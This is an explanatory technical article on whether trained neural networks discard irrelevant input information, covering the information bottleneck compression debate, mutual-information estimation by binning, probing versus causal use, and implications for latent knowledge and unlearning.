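# Do trained neural networks discard what they do not need, and what does that imply for latent knowledge?

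## What would it mean for a trained network to discard information?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting the network until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Most of the information in an input is irrelevant to any one task. A program that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, does not need the colour of the ink. Since 2017, researchers have disputed whether networks discard this irrelevant information during training or keep it without using it.

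The dispute began over why networks do well on inputs outside their training examples. It has since spread to language models, because several claims about them depend on whether information that no longer affects the output is gone or still there. One is that a model may have latent knowledge, something it represents and can use but does not report. Others are that models have abilities they do not show, and that "unlearning" procedures really remove what a model knew. The word "information" can also mean several different things in these claims.

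### Layers, weights and a two-bit example

A layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds constants (which also count as weights) and passes each result through a fixed curve called the activation function. The outgoing numbers are σ(Wh + b), where h is the incoming numbers, W is the table of weights, b is the constants and σ is the activation function. These outgoing numbers are the layer's activations, and they vary with the input, while the weights stay the same for every input once training has stopped.

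Training finds the weights by gradient descent. A loss function L scores how badly the network does on the examples, and each step moves the weights w slightly in the direction that lowers the score:

w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. Practical versions estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, so the path is noisy. A weight that makes no difference to the loss has a slope of zero, so the rule does not change it.

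A toy case shows most of the difficulties. Suppose the input X is two fair coin flips, A and B, each 0 or 1, and the correct label Y is A, so a network does not need B. Three networks all answer correctly and differ only in what their middle layer T computes. In the first, T is the pair (A, B). In the second, T is A alone. In the third, T is the number A + 0.01B, which a neuron with weights 1 and 0.01 produces. A final step that answers 1 whenever this T exceeds 0.5 still recovers A without error.

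### Counting bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. One fair flip has an entropy of 1 bit, so X has 2. The mutual information between X and T is the drop in that uncertainty for someone who learns T:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

where H(X|T) is the average entropy that remains in X once T is known. The layer (A, B) leaves no uncertainty and so has 2 bits of mutual information with the input. The layer A has 1.

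The layer A + 0.01B also has 2 bits of mutual information with the input. It takes a different value for each of the four possible inputs (0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01), and mutual information depends only on whether values differ, not on how far apart they are. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) treats this as one of the measure's advantages, because any invertible re-encoding of a layer leaves the mutual information unchanged and it does not matter which neuron encodes what.

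Information stored this way is fragile. Rounding the layer to the nearest tenth collapses its four values into two, which leaves exactly 1 bit. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead leaves about 1.002 bits, with A almost intact and B almost entirely lost. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out more generally, in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, that a network without randomness can encode its input in "arbitrarily fine variations" of a layer. The number of bits an experimenter finds there can then depend on how coarsely they round.

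One theorem constrains all such counts. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, with no other access to the input, so whatever a layer holds about the input had to be in the layer before. This is the data-processing inequality. For layers T₁, T₂ and so on it gives

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

and the same ordering holds for information about the label, which starts from I(X;Y) and can only shrink. Processing never adds mutual information. It need not remove any either: the step from (A, B) to A + 0.01B squeezes two numbers into one and loses nothing. The inequality also compares different layers at one moment. It is silent on whether a given layer holds less about the input late in training than it did early on, and that is what the 2017 dispute was about.

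### The ideal summary

Statisticians call a summary that keeps what matters and nothing else a minimal sufficient statistic. A function S(X) of the input is sufficient for the label Y if it retains all the information the input has about Y, so that I(S(X);Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. All three layers in the toy case are sufficient, but only A is minimal, because A can be computed from (A, B) and from A + 0.01B, while neither of those can be computed from A.

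Compact summaries of this exact kind exist only for special families of probability distributions. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, therefore replaced the strict requirement with a trade-off. Their motivating case was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and yet loses nothing about the words. What counts as relevant depends on the second variable, though: for someone who wants to identify the speaker, the transcript has thrown away the wrong part. The information bottleneck objective looks for the representation T, possibly a random function of X, that achieves

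min I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The first term penalizes each bit of information the representation keeps about the input. The second rewards each bit about the label, and β sets the weight of that reward relative to the penalty. At β = 0, the best choice is to map every input to the same point. As β grows, the best representation can retain more detail.

| Middle layer T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
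| (A, B) | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| A + 0.01B | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| A + 0.01B, to the nearest tenth | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant layer has the lowest score when β is below 1, and A does when β is above 1, whether β is 1.1 or 1,000. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that whenever the input fully determines the label, as it does in many classification tasks, a bare copy of the label is optimal for every β above 1. (They attach the multiplier to the other term, so the corresponding range in their paper is 0 to 1.) Changing β was supposed to give finer or coarser summaries, but in these tasks it in effect switches between only two.

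Ordinary training also doesn't use this objective. As Kolchinsky and colleagues point out, the standard classification loss has no explicit penalty on I(X;T). It depends only on how well a layer predicts the label, whatever else the layer carries, so all three toy networks do equally well. If training discards B, it must do so as a side effect, which is why Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that networks pass through a long "compression phase" attracted so much attention.

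### Absent, hard to read, unused

The layer A contains no information about B, so no decoder, however powerful, can predict B better than a coin flip. The layer A + 0.01B does contain information about B, which can be recovered with precise enough measurements and the right formula. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from another network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a kind of thermometer. The probe converts a weighted sum of a layer's activations into probabilities and does not affect the network under study.

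A linear probe can read B perfectly from a layer that stores two bits as (A, B). If the layer instead stores them as the single number A + 0.01B, the probe fails, even with unlimited numerical precision. The probe's predicted probability can only rise or only fall as the activation increases, but the correct value of B goes 0, 1, 0, 1 as the activation rises through 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01. The best linear probe extracts less than a ten-thousandth of a bit from this layer, although the mutual information between the layer and B is still one full bit.

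Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this gap into a definition. Fix a family V of decoders, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log-loss, −log of the probability given to the correct answer, that any decoder in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the same quantity for decoders that see nothing. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement:

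I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible decoder, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. When V is restricted, computation can increase the quantity. For example, subtracting the nearest whole number from the layer A + 0.01B and multiplying the remainder by 100 gives B. A linear probe cannot do this calculation, but it can get the whole bit from the result. The mutual information with B is 1 bit both before and after the calculation.

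Xu and colleagues give encryption as their example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, yet a program that handles ordinary language can get almost no information from the encrypted message and a good deal from the plain text. They describe their measure, V-information, as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, says there is no violation because a transformation only makes existing information more usable. The two papers differ only in wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and V-information is a different quantity that does not obey it.

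Real networks behave this way too. Alain and Bengio attached probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 in the last block they list, although by the inequality later layers cannot hold more information about the image. The first figure somewhat overstates the contrast, because they kept the probes small by pooling each channel over the whole picture, which left the probe at the input with only three numbers. Their small network for handwritten digits gives a cleaner result. Before any training, its randomly weighted layers made the digits easier for the probe to classify, cutting its error from 8% to 2%, even though they had learned nothing about digits and added no information.

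*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the activations of BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018) contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. If so, a probe cannot reveal how much grammatical information the network has gathered, because the input sentence already fixes that amount. It can only show how easily the information can be extracted, which depends on the probe. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of probing, Belinkov (2021) warns against taking either a probe's success or its failure at face value. A probe that scores well may have memorised its own training data, so Hewitt and Liang proposed running it again on randomly assigned labels and reporting the difference. Non-linear probes often scored well on the real task and not much worse on the random one.

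The fact that a probe can easily read a property does not show that the network uses it either. Suppose that in the network with the layer (A, B), the final step gives B a weight of zero. A probe can still read B with perfect accuracy, even though B has no effect on the output. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the network learn separately, and that a probe's success shows that activations correlate with a property, but not that the property contributes to the network's output. To test for use, one has to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

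Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probed and intervened on a vision transformer fine-tuned to count simple shapes. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a set of activations for each patch, plus a summary set from which it takes its answer. In the final layers, a linear probe on an object's patch gave the correct count more than 90% of the time, yet copying in that patch's activations from an image with a different count did not change the answer. This is partly due to the design, since patches have little or no opportunity to affect the summary in the last layers. The opposite mismatch in the middle layers is harder to explain. The probe did poorly there, but the same copying could change the answer from 1 to 2, so the network was using information that the probe had missed.

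Whether information counts as "unused" also depends on whether one asks about the network's calculation or its result. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover the current nesting depth, at a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions that encode depth did not reduce accuracy. By contrast, blocking the one connection that links a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, against 1.4 for a random connection. Further interventions nonetheless indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine which positions the network attends to. Similarly, in the toy case, a final step that answers 1 when A + 0.3B exceeds 0.5 includes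 B in its sum, though B never changes the answer.

### Losing an input and losing knowledge

The discussion so far concerns activations, and so what a network retains about its current input. What it has learned is in the weights. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, describe the weights as representing past data (the training set) and the activations as representing future inputs. The corresponding quantity for the weights is I(w;D), the mutual information between the weights w and the training set D. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) describes two extremes, one where the weights memorise the whole dataset and one where they are constant or pure noise and contain no information about it.

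A network can lose information about its input without losing what it learned in training, and vice versa. The network whose middle layer is A has weights 1 and 0 on its two inputs. It discards B from every input, but it has lost nothing it learned, because training produced those weights. If the final-step weights of the network with the layer (A, B) are scrambled, its middle layer still holds both bits of every input, but the rule that the label is A is gone. Similarly, a language model could lose the exact wording of a prompt as the prompt passes through its layers and still have the capital of Peru in its weights. Another could preserve every word of the prompt without ever having learned the capital. Recovering a prompt from activations is therefore not evidence that an unlearning procedure failed, and a drop in I(X;T) is not evidence that one worked.

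The number of bits a network holds about its training set does not measure its knowledge. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play at board games from the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by classical information theory the finished weights contain almost no information. They propose a measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It is a counterpart, for weights, to usable information. They suggest estimating it roughly as the area between the training-loss curve and its final value. Randomly shuffled pixels have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because they contain nothing to learn.

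There is one formal link between the information in a network's weights and the information in its activations. Achille and colleagues define the effective information in a layer as what remains after perturbing the weights by about as much as the task tolerates. They show, under certain approximations, that less information in the weights means less effective information in the activations. The bound does not hold in reverse, so compressed activations do not limit how much information the weights contain. It also covers only information the network itself can use. They write that surplus information about an input may remain for an outside decoder to find, because "nothing obliges the network to destroy it".

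## Did the first experiments show networks compressing their inputs?

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tested the idea on a network small enough that they could run all 2¹² = 4,096 possible twelve-bit inputs through it. Each bit stood for one of twelve points spread over a sphere. The network had to give a yes-or-no answer, and rotating the sphere did not change the correct answer. An input carried 12 bits of information, while the correct label carried about 1 because the answer was yes for about half the inputs. A minimal summary of the input would therefore drop roughly 11 of the 12 bits.

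The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, from input to output. Its activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained it for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) by stochastic gradient descent, whose updates are noisy because each uses a random batch of the data. They repeated the training from 50 random sets of starting weights.

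### The information plane

They estimated the information in a layer by dividing each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and recording which bin its output fell into for each of the 4,096 inputs. In the three-neuron layer, each input produces a pattern of three bin numbers, such as (4, 17, 30). A given input always produces the same pattern, so the estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the patterns. The estimate is 12 bits if every input has its own pattern, 10 bits if the inputs share 1,024 patterns with four inputs to each, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two patterns. The estimate of I(T;Y) depends on how well a pattern predicts the label.

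Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then plotted each layer on a chart they called the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a single point at any moment and traces a path over the course of training. A layer that kept only the label would sit at the top left, with 1 bit on each axis.

In the fitting phase, which lasted the first few hundred epochs, the deeper layers moved up and to the right as they gained information about both the input and the label. The compression phase followed and lasted thousands of epochs, which was most of training by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account. The layers drifted left as they lost information about the input, while their information about the label stayed the same or rose slightly. They finished close to the theoretical limit, the curve of best possible trade-offs between the two quantities.

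This happened when the network trained on most of the data. When it trained on only 5%, the layers lost information about the label as well as the input late in training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby took the loss of label information as a sign of overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training examples that do not hold for other inputs.

They attributed the drift to noise in the gradients. Early in training, most batches push the weights in similar directions, so the average gradient is large compared with its variation from batch to batch. Once the training error is small, the average gradient becomes smaller than that variation. The weights then wander at random among settings that fit the training data about equally well, like a particle diffusing through a liquid. After enough wandering, the distribution of the weights should be as random as it can be while keeping the training error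 small.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that such weights would also maximize H(X|T), the uncertainty that remains about the input X given the layer T. Because H(X) is fixed, this amounts to compression. They used the same reasoning to explain why networks with more layers needed fewer epochs. In their account, each layer only has to compress what the previous one passes on, and diffusion takes disproportionately longer when there is more to compress.

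This account claims that layers lose information about the input, that this loss is why networks generalise (do well on new inputs), and that noise in training causes the loss. A network could compress without any benefit, or for reasons unrelated to noise, so each claim needs its own evidence. The claim about generalisation had some theoretical support. Geiger (2020) notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a review of this literature, that when the number of possible inputs is finite, a proven upper bound on generalisation error includes an estimate of I(X;T). However, an upper bound does not imply that a network with a high I(X;T) will generalise badly.

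### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed all three claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), which they updated for a journal under the same title (2019). They first ran the original code and got the same two phases. Both sides agreed that the chart looked as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had drawn it.

The critics then replaced tanh with ReLU, which was already far more common in practice and which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so the critics could not reuse bins between −1 and 1. Instead, they took the largest activation the network produced at any point in training and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. By this measure, mutual information with the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and no compression phase appeared.

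To explain the difference they used a network of three neurons, one each for input, hidden layer and output. The input X follows a standard normal distribution, the hidden activation is h = f(wX) for a single weight w, and T is the bin that h falls into. Since X determines T,

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of landing in bin i. For a bin with edges bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁, this is the probability that X lies between f⁻¹(bᵢ)/w and f⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w, which one can look up in a table of the normal distribution.

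With tanh and 30 bins from −1 to 1, each bin is 1/15 wide and the top bin starts at 14/15. The output of tanh exceeds 14/15 when its argument exceeds 1.68, so an input X lands in the top bin if it is above 1.68/w and in the bottom bin if it is below −1.68/w. The table gives the results for four weights. For comparison, the last column uses ReLU with bins of the same width, extending up to the largest activation.

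| Weight w | Inputs in the two end bins (tanh) | I(X;T), tanh | I(X;T), ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.64 bits | 1.14 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 bits | 5.11 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 bits | 6.80 bits |

At w = 0.1 the tanh outputs stay close to zero, and about 96% of inputs fall in the six middle bins. At w = 1 the outputs spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, so the entropy is near its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. At larger w the outputs pile up at the two ends. At w = 100 each end bin holds about 49.3% of inputs, and together they contribute 2 × 0.493 × log₂(1/0.493) ≈ 1.01 bits. The remaining 1.3% of inputs, spread over the other 28 bins, add about 0.14 bits. As w grows further, the entropy approaches 1 bit, the information in the sign of X.

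A tanh network moves down this column as it trains, because its weights start small and grow. Saxe and colleagues argue that the weights have to grow for the network to learn most tasks of interest. Those tasks need a nonlinear function, and tanh is almost linear near zero, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function of its input. In their own networks, the weights grew and the activations in the last three tanh layers ended up bunched at the two extremes, which is called saturation. Saturation is another possible reason training slows down in the compression phase. The slope of tanh at 3 is about 1% of its slope at 0, so very little gradient passes back through a saturated neuron.

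The estimates in the table are the opposite of what the functions' effects on the input would suggest. For any w above zero, tanh(wX) is invertible, so exact arithmetic would recover X however large w became. ReLU discards the size of every negative input at every w. Yet as w grows, the estimate falls for tanh and rises for ReLU. In both columns, it depends on how widely the activations spread compared with a fixed bin width.

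This also weakens the critics' ReLU result as evidence that ReLU networks retain what tanh networks lose. Geiger points out that ReLU activations start small and spread over a larger range during training, which by itself raises an estimate made with fixed bins. The ReLU experiment still shows that the compression phase doesn't always appear in the chart.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the tanh network while changing only the bins. They spaced the bin edges evenly in the neuron's net input (wX in the three-neuron model) instead of its output, which made the output bins much narrower near −1 and 1. With these bins, the estimate for the three-neuron model kept rising over the range of weights where it had previously fallen. In the full-sized network, trained as before, most layers no longer showed compression.

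### Does compression help a network generalise?

If compression causes generalisation, networks that generalise well ought to compress. Saxe and colleagues looked for exceptions among linear networks, which have no activation function to saturate. They used a "teacher" network with random weights to generate examples, applying its weights to Gaussian inputs and adding noise, and trained a "student" network on those examples. They could then calculate the student's true error on new inputs and its mutual information exactly, without bins. Calculating the mutual information requires some noise in the hidden layer, so they added Gaussian noise of variance 1 only for this calculation, not in the network itself.

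A student with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons learned the task with little overfitting, and its hidden layer showed no compression. Another student overfitted badly, and its path along the input axis looked much the same. Similar paths therefore went with very different performance on new inputs. (The paper attributes the overfitting to a match between the number of inputs and the number of examples, but it gives 100 of each for both students, so one of the figures may be a misprint or some other setting may have differed.)

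They also produced the reverse case, compression without good generalisation. When they trained the original tanh network on 30% of the data, it compressed substantially but overfitted modestly over eight runs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already reported that with few examples the late phase loses information about the label, which weakens this objection. They could reply that compression helps only when there is enough training data for the network to learn what to keep. The linear and ReLU networks that generalised without a compression phase are harder to fit into the theory.

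An appendix to the 2019 version gives a simpler argument. Take a linear network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Multiplying w₁ by some number and dividing w₂ by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the two networks generalise identically. But with a standard normal input and added noise of variance 1, the hidden neuron has ½ log₂(1 + w₁²) bits of mutual information with the input, which is 0.5 bits for weights of 1 and 1 and 3.33 bits for weights of 10 and 0.1. Since mutual information can change while the network's behaviour stays the same, it cannot on its own determine how well the network generalises.

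The linear experiments have a limitation that Saxe and colleagues acknowledge. All of their inputs varied equally and the teacher's weights were independent of one another, so no direction in the input was special. In real data, the directions with the most variation may also be the ones that matter most for the task, and they did not test that case. (They did run a version with deliberately irrelevant inputs, in which the network lost information about those inputs while it gained information overall.)

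Two later studies in Geiger's review gave the original claim some support, finding that better generalisation went with more compression in the final output layer. Geiger considers this plausible because an output layer has fewer distinct patterns left as it grows more confident in its answers. But the original claim was that hidden layers discard irrelevant detail and that networks generalise because of it. After reviewing the literature up to 2020, Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

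### Training without sampling noise

Saxe and colleagues tested the claim about noise by training tanh and ReLU networks with two methods. One was stochastic gradient descent with a single random example per step. The other was full-batch gradient descent, which uses all of the training examples at every step, so nothing is random once the starting weights are set and the weights cannot diffuse. The tanh networks compressed robustly under both methods, while the ReLU networks did so under neither.

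They also checked the switch from drift to diffusion directly, by tracking the ratio of the average gradient's size to the gradient's variation. This ratio dropped during training in every network they examined, including ReLU networks and linear ones that never compressed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had identified a real and apparently quite general change in how training proceeds, but it occurs with or without compression.

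Their theoretical objection is that random weights don't necessarily imply uncertainty about the input. In the toy layer from the previous section, the layer computes A + vB, the label is A, and the task leaves v free within some range. Diffusion might leave v at 0.37 in one training run and at −0.42 in the next. Someone who knows only that v is random is very uncertain about its value, but in any particular run v is a fixed number. With v = 0.37, the layer takes the values 0, 0.37, 1 and 1.37, which reveal B completely. Only v = 0 would remove B. The maximum-entropy argument describes variation across training runs, whereas H(X|T) concerns variation across inputs to one trained network, and Saxe and colleagues see no general reason why maximizing one should maximize the other.

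The full-batch result shows that sampling noise isn't necessary for the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw, though noise could still add to compression in other networks. Geiger cites one study in which stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than Adam, another popular training method, but Adam normally uses random batches too, so the comparison does little to isolate the effect of noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had also suggested that simpler methods of random relaxation might speed up training by replacing gradient descent in the long second phase. There is little reason to expect that to work if diffusion doesn't drive compression.

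### The exchange on OpenReview

The two sides argued in public before the critics' paper was published. Saxe and his co-authors had submitted it anonymously to the International Conference on Learning Representations, which posts submissions and reviews on the website OpenReview. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases.

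The complaint about estimation was reasonable to raise. The critics used the original code and bins for tanh, but they had to invent a binning scheme for ReLU, and their main result depended on that scheme. Adrian Colyer's blog post on the anonymous draft, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), shares the paper's title and describes the ReLU result in terms of binning alone.

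The critics replied with two other estimators. One, a kernel density estimator, treats each activation as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud and measures how much the clouds overlap. On the original task, averaged over 50 repetitions, it gave the same qualitative result as binning: tanh layers compressed, though less strongly, and ReLU layers did not. The critics also applied it to larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, which used a saturating function instead of ReLU. The MNIST result comes from a single training run, because the calculation required a lot of computation.

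The other estimator infers a layer's entropy from the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbours. Again, several tanh layers could show compression and ReLU layers did not. Results for two other activation functions also fitted the explanation. Softsign, which levels off at both ends but more gently than tanh, compressed modestly, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, did not compress.

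These checks show that the result did not depend on one set of bins. But the three methods are not fully independent, because each measures activations against a fixed scale (a bin width, the size of a Gaussian cloud or a plain distance). If ReLU activations spread out during training, that alone tends to raise all three estimates. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's ReLU counterexample is also limited, because one network that shows both phases cannot establish that networks in general do. Geiger argues that results from different estimators don't really contradict each other, because the estimators measure different things even though their plots have the same axis labels.

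The critics, Saxe and colleagues, softened their position between the 2018 and 2019 versions of their paper. The 2018 introduction says that ReLU "does not exhibit a compression phase". The 2019 version adds "under standard training procedures", and its discussion section says only that functions like ReLU "do not always compress". The 2019 abstract also adds a clause attributing the three original claims to the assumptions needed to get a finite value for mutual information.

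By then the critics had a strong case that the compression phase was not universal, that networks could generalise without it, and that it did not require noisy training. Lorenzen and colleagues later confirmed the ReLU result on the 2017 task, using networks whose mutual information they could compute exactly. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had shown less than they claimed, but they had shown that as a small tanh network trains, its activations for different inputs fall into fewer and fewer of the 30-bin patterns. This did not necessarily mean that the layers had lost information about the input. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers of both the tanh and the ReLU network kept all 12 bits throughout training.

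## What do the compression measurements measure?

Saxe and colleagues found the full 12 bits when they used very fine bins, as theory predicts for a tanh network. A tanh neuron computes tanh(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of its inputs. Because tanh is strictly increasing, two inputs x and x′ give the same output only if w·(x − x′) is exactly zero. For each pair of inputs, the weights that satisfy this equation form a slice with zero volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line has no area. The 4,096 inputs make about 8.4 million pairs, and that many slices together still have zero volume. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of lying on one, and training would reach one only by an exact coincidence.

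In exact arithmetic, even a single neuron gives each of the 4,096 inputs its own output. The same argument applies at each later layer, so the input can be recovered from any layer's output, however narrow the layer. I(X;T) therefore equals H(X), which is 12 bits (ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats), at every layer and in every epoch. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the movements in the earlier charts "must be due to estimation errors rather than changes in mutual information".

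If the input can take any value in a range, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite. Such an input has infinitely many binary digits, each of which can add up to one bit, and an invertible function preserves them all. Geiger cites a proof of this for tanh and several other common activation functions. Plain ReLU is a partial exception for finite datasets because it can merge inputs. If two inputs give every neuron in a layer a negative sum, the layer outputs all zeros for both.

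The vertical axis of the information plane, I(T;Y), has the same problem. A layer that identifies the input also determines the label, so the true I(T;Y) in the 2017 tanh network is 1 bit from the first epoch, before the network has learned anything. Neither the fitting phase nor the compression phase in that chart can therefore reflect a change in the true mutual information.

### How the bins shape the curve

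Geiger illustrates the effect of bin width with an imaginary layer that receives 512 inputs from four equally common classes. Its activations form four tight, well-separated clusters, one per class. Bins wide enough to cover all four clusters give an estimate of 0 bits. Bins that separate the clusters but not the points inside them give 2 bits, the entropy of the class. Bins narrow enough to isolate every point give log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The activations are the same in all three cases, and each one identifies its input. Halving every activation has the same effect as doubling the bin width, so a layer can also appear to lose information when its activations merely shrink.

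Binning also caps the estimate, whatever the network does. The output layer of the 2017 network had two neurons, but their outputs were probabilities that summed to 1, so the second added no information. With 30 bins, the estimate for that layer could not exceed log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 of the 12 bits.

Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves for the 2017 network at several bin widths and found that the shape changed with the width. As the bins narrowed, the curves approached a flat line at 8.3 nats.

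### Noise inside the network

I(X;T) can vary only if something in the network destroys information. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden neuron, in training and in use. Unlike in the measurements of Saxe and colleagues, the next layer receives the noisy values, so any detail the noise obscures is lost to the network as well as to the experimenter.

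The method is informative about ordinary networks only if the noise changes them little. To check this, Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional networks (a standard design for images) on the MNIST digits, from eight random starts at each noise level. On average, the networks misclassified 50 of 10,000 validation images without noise, 50 with β = 0.05, 51 with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2 and 2,200 with β = 0.5. At low noise, their activations also resembled those of the noiseless networks.

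A single tanh neuron shows how information falls in such a network. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. It learned a bias of about −2.3 times its weight w, which puts the boundary between the classes at about 2.3. The table shows what happens to the neuron as w grows, with β = 0.01.

| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3, before noise | I(X;T) with noise |
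|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 2.0 bits |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 0.8 bits |

At w = 0.5, the closest two outputs are six standard deviations apart, so the noise rarely makes one look like the other. At w = 1, the outputs for −3 and −1 differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation and are practically indistinguishable. At w = 3, the output for 1 is also practically indistinguishable from those two, and the neuron transmits little more than the label. Without noise, it would transmit 2 bits at every weight except zero.

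The information falls only if the noise is small enough that the three inputs can be told apart at the start. With much larger noise, the inputs overlap from the start, and the information only rises as the two classes separate. Whether the same clustering appears as compression can therefore depend on β.

The full 2017 network behaved similarly. With tanh and β = 0.005, it classified 97% of test inputs correctly. Information in its three-neuron layer rose at first, then began to fall around epoch 80, when the activations started to cluster. Later the neurons saturated and pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible outputs, and the information fell further. Distances between activations confirmed that each cluster consisted mostly of inputs from one class.

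Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that kept its weights from growing, so that few neurons saturated. The tight clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. This is stronger evidence that clustering produces the compression than a matching pair of curves, because they intervened on the clustering and the compression changed with it. Test accuracy was slightly higher, at 98%. The test loss did not rise in the penalised network, whereas in the unpenalised one it began to rise at around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. That counts against the idea that compression causes generalisation, though the penalty may have helped in other ways.

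Clustering can also happen without saturation. A version of the network with no activation function lost information because projecting the data onto fewer and fewer neurons packed the points together. With ReLU there was almost no compression. Many activations gathered at zero, but others moved towards large positive values, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

### Binned estimates as a measure of clustering

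The binned estimate, which is the entropy of the bin patterns, is high when the activations spread over many bins and low when they concentrate in a few. Goldfeld and colleagues computed this entropy, using bins ten times as wide as β, and the true mutual information in their noisy networks. The values differed, but the two curves rose and fell together. The researchers concluded that the 2017 experiments had been tracking clustering.

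Geiger gives a somewhat broader version of the explanation. He argues that most reported compression is compatible with activations shrinking or clustering, and that one can rule out a real fall in I(X;T) for many of these networks.

In larger networks, binning can fail to detect even the clustering. When Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron of an MNIST network only two bins, one for negative and one for positive outputs, the entropy stayed at about ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats in every layer throughout training, because nearly every one of the 10,000 images had its own pattern of signs. Yet after a single epoch, the distances between activations showed that images of the same digit had moved closer together in the last two layers. The entropy of most individual neurons in the third layer also fell during training. A layer with over a hundred neurons has so many possible sign patterns that images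 can move much closer together and still all have different ones.

### Networks that round their own activations

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by training networks that rounded every activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits). The rounding happened before the activations reached the next layer, so later layers could not use the differences it removed, whereas they still can when an experimenter bins activations afterwards. On the 2017 task, they computed the mutual information exactly by counting activation patterns over all 4,096 possible inputs. They averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

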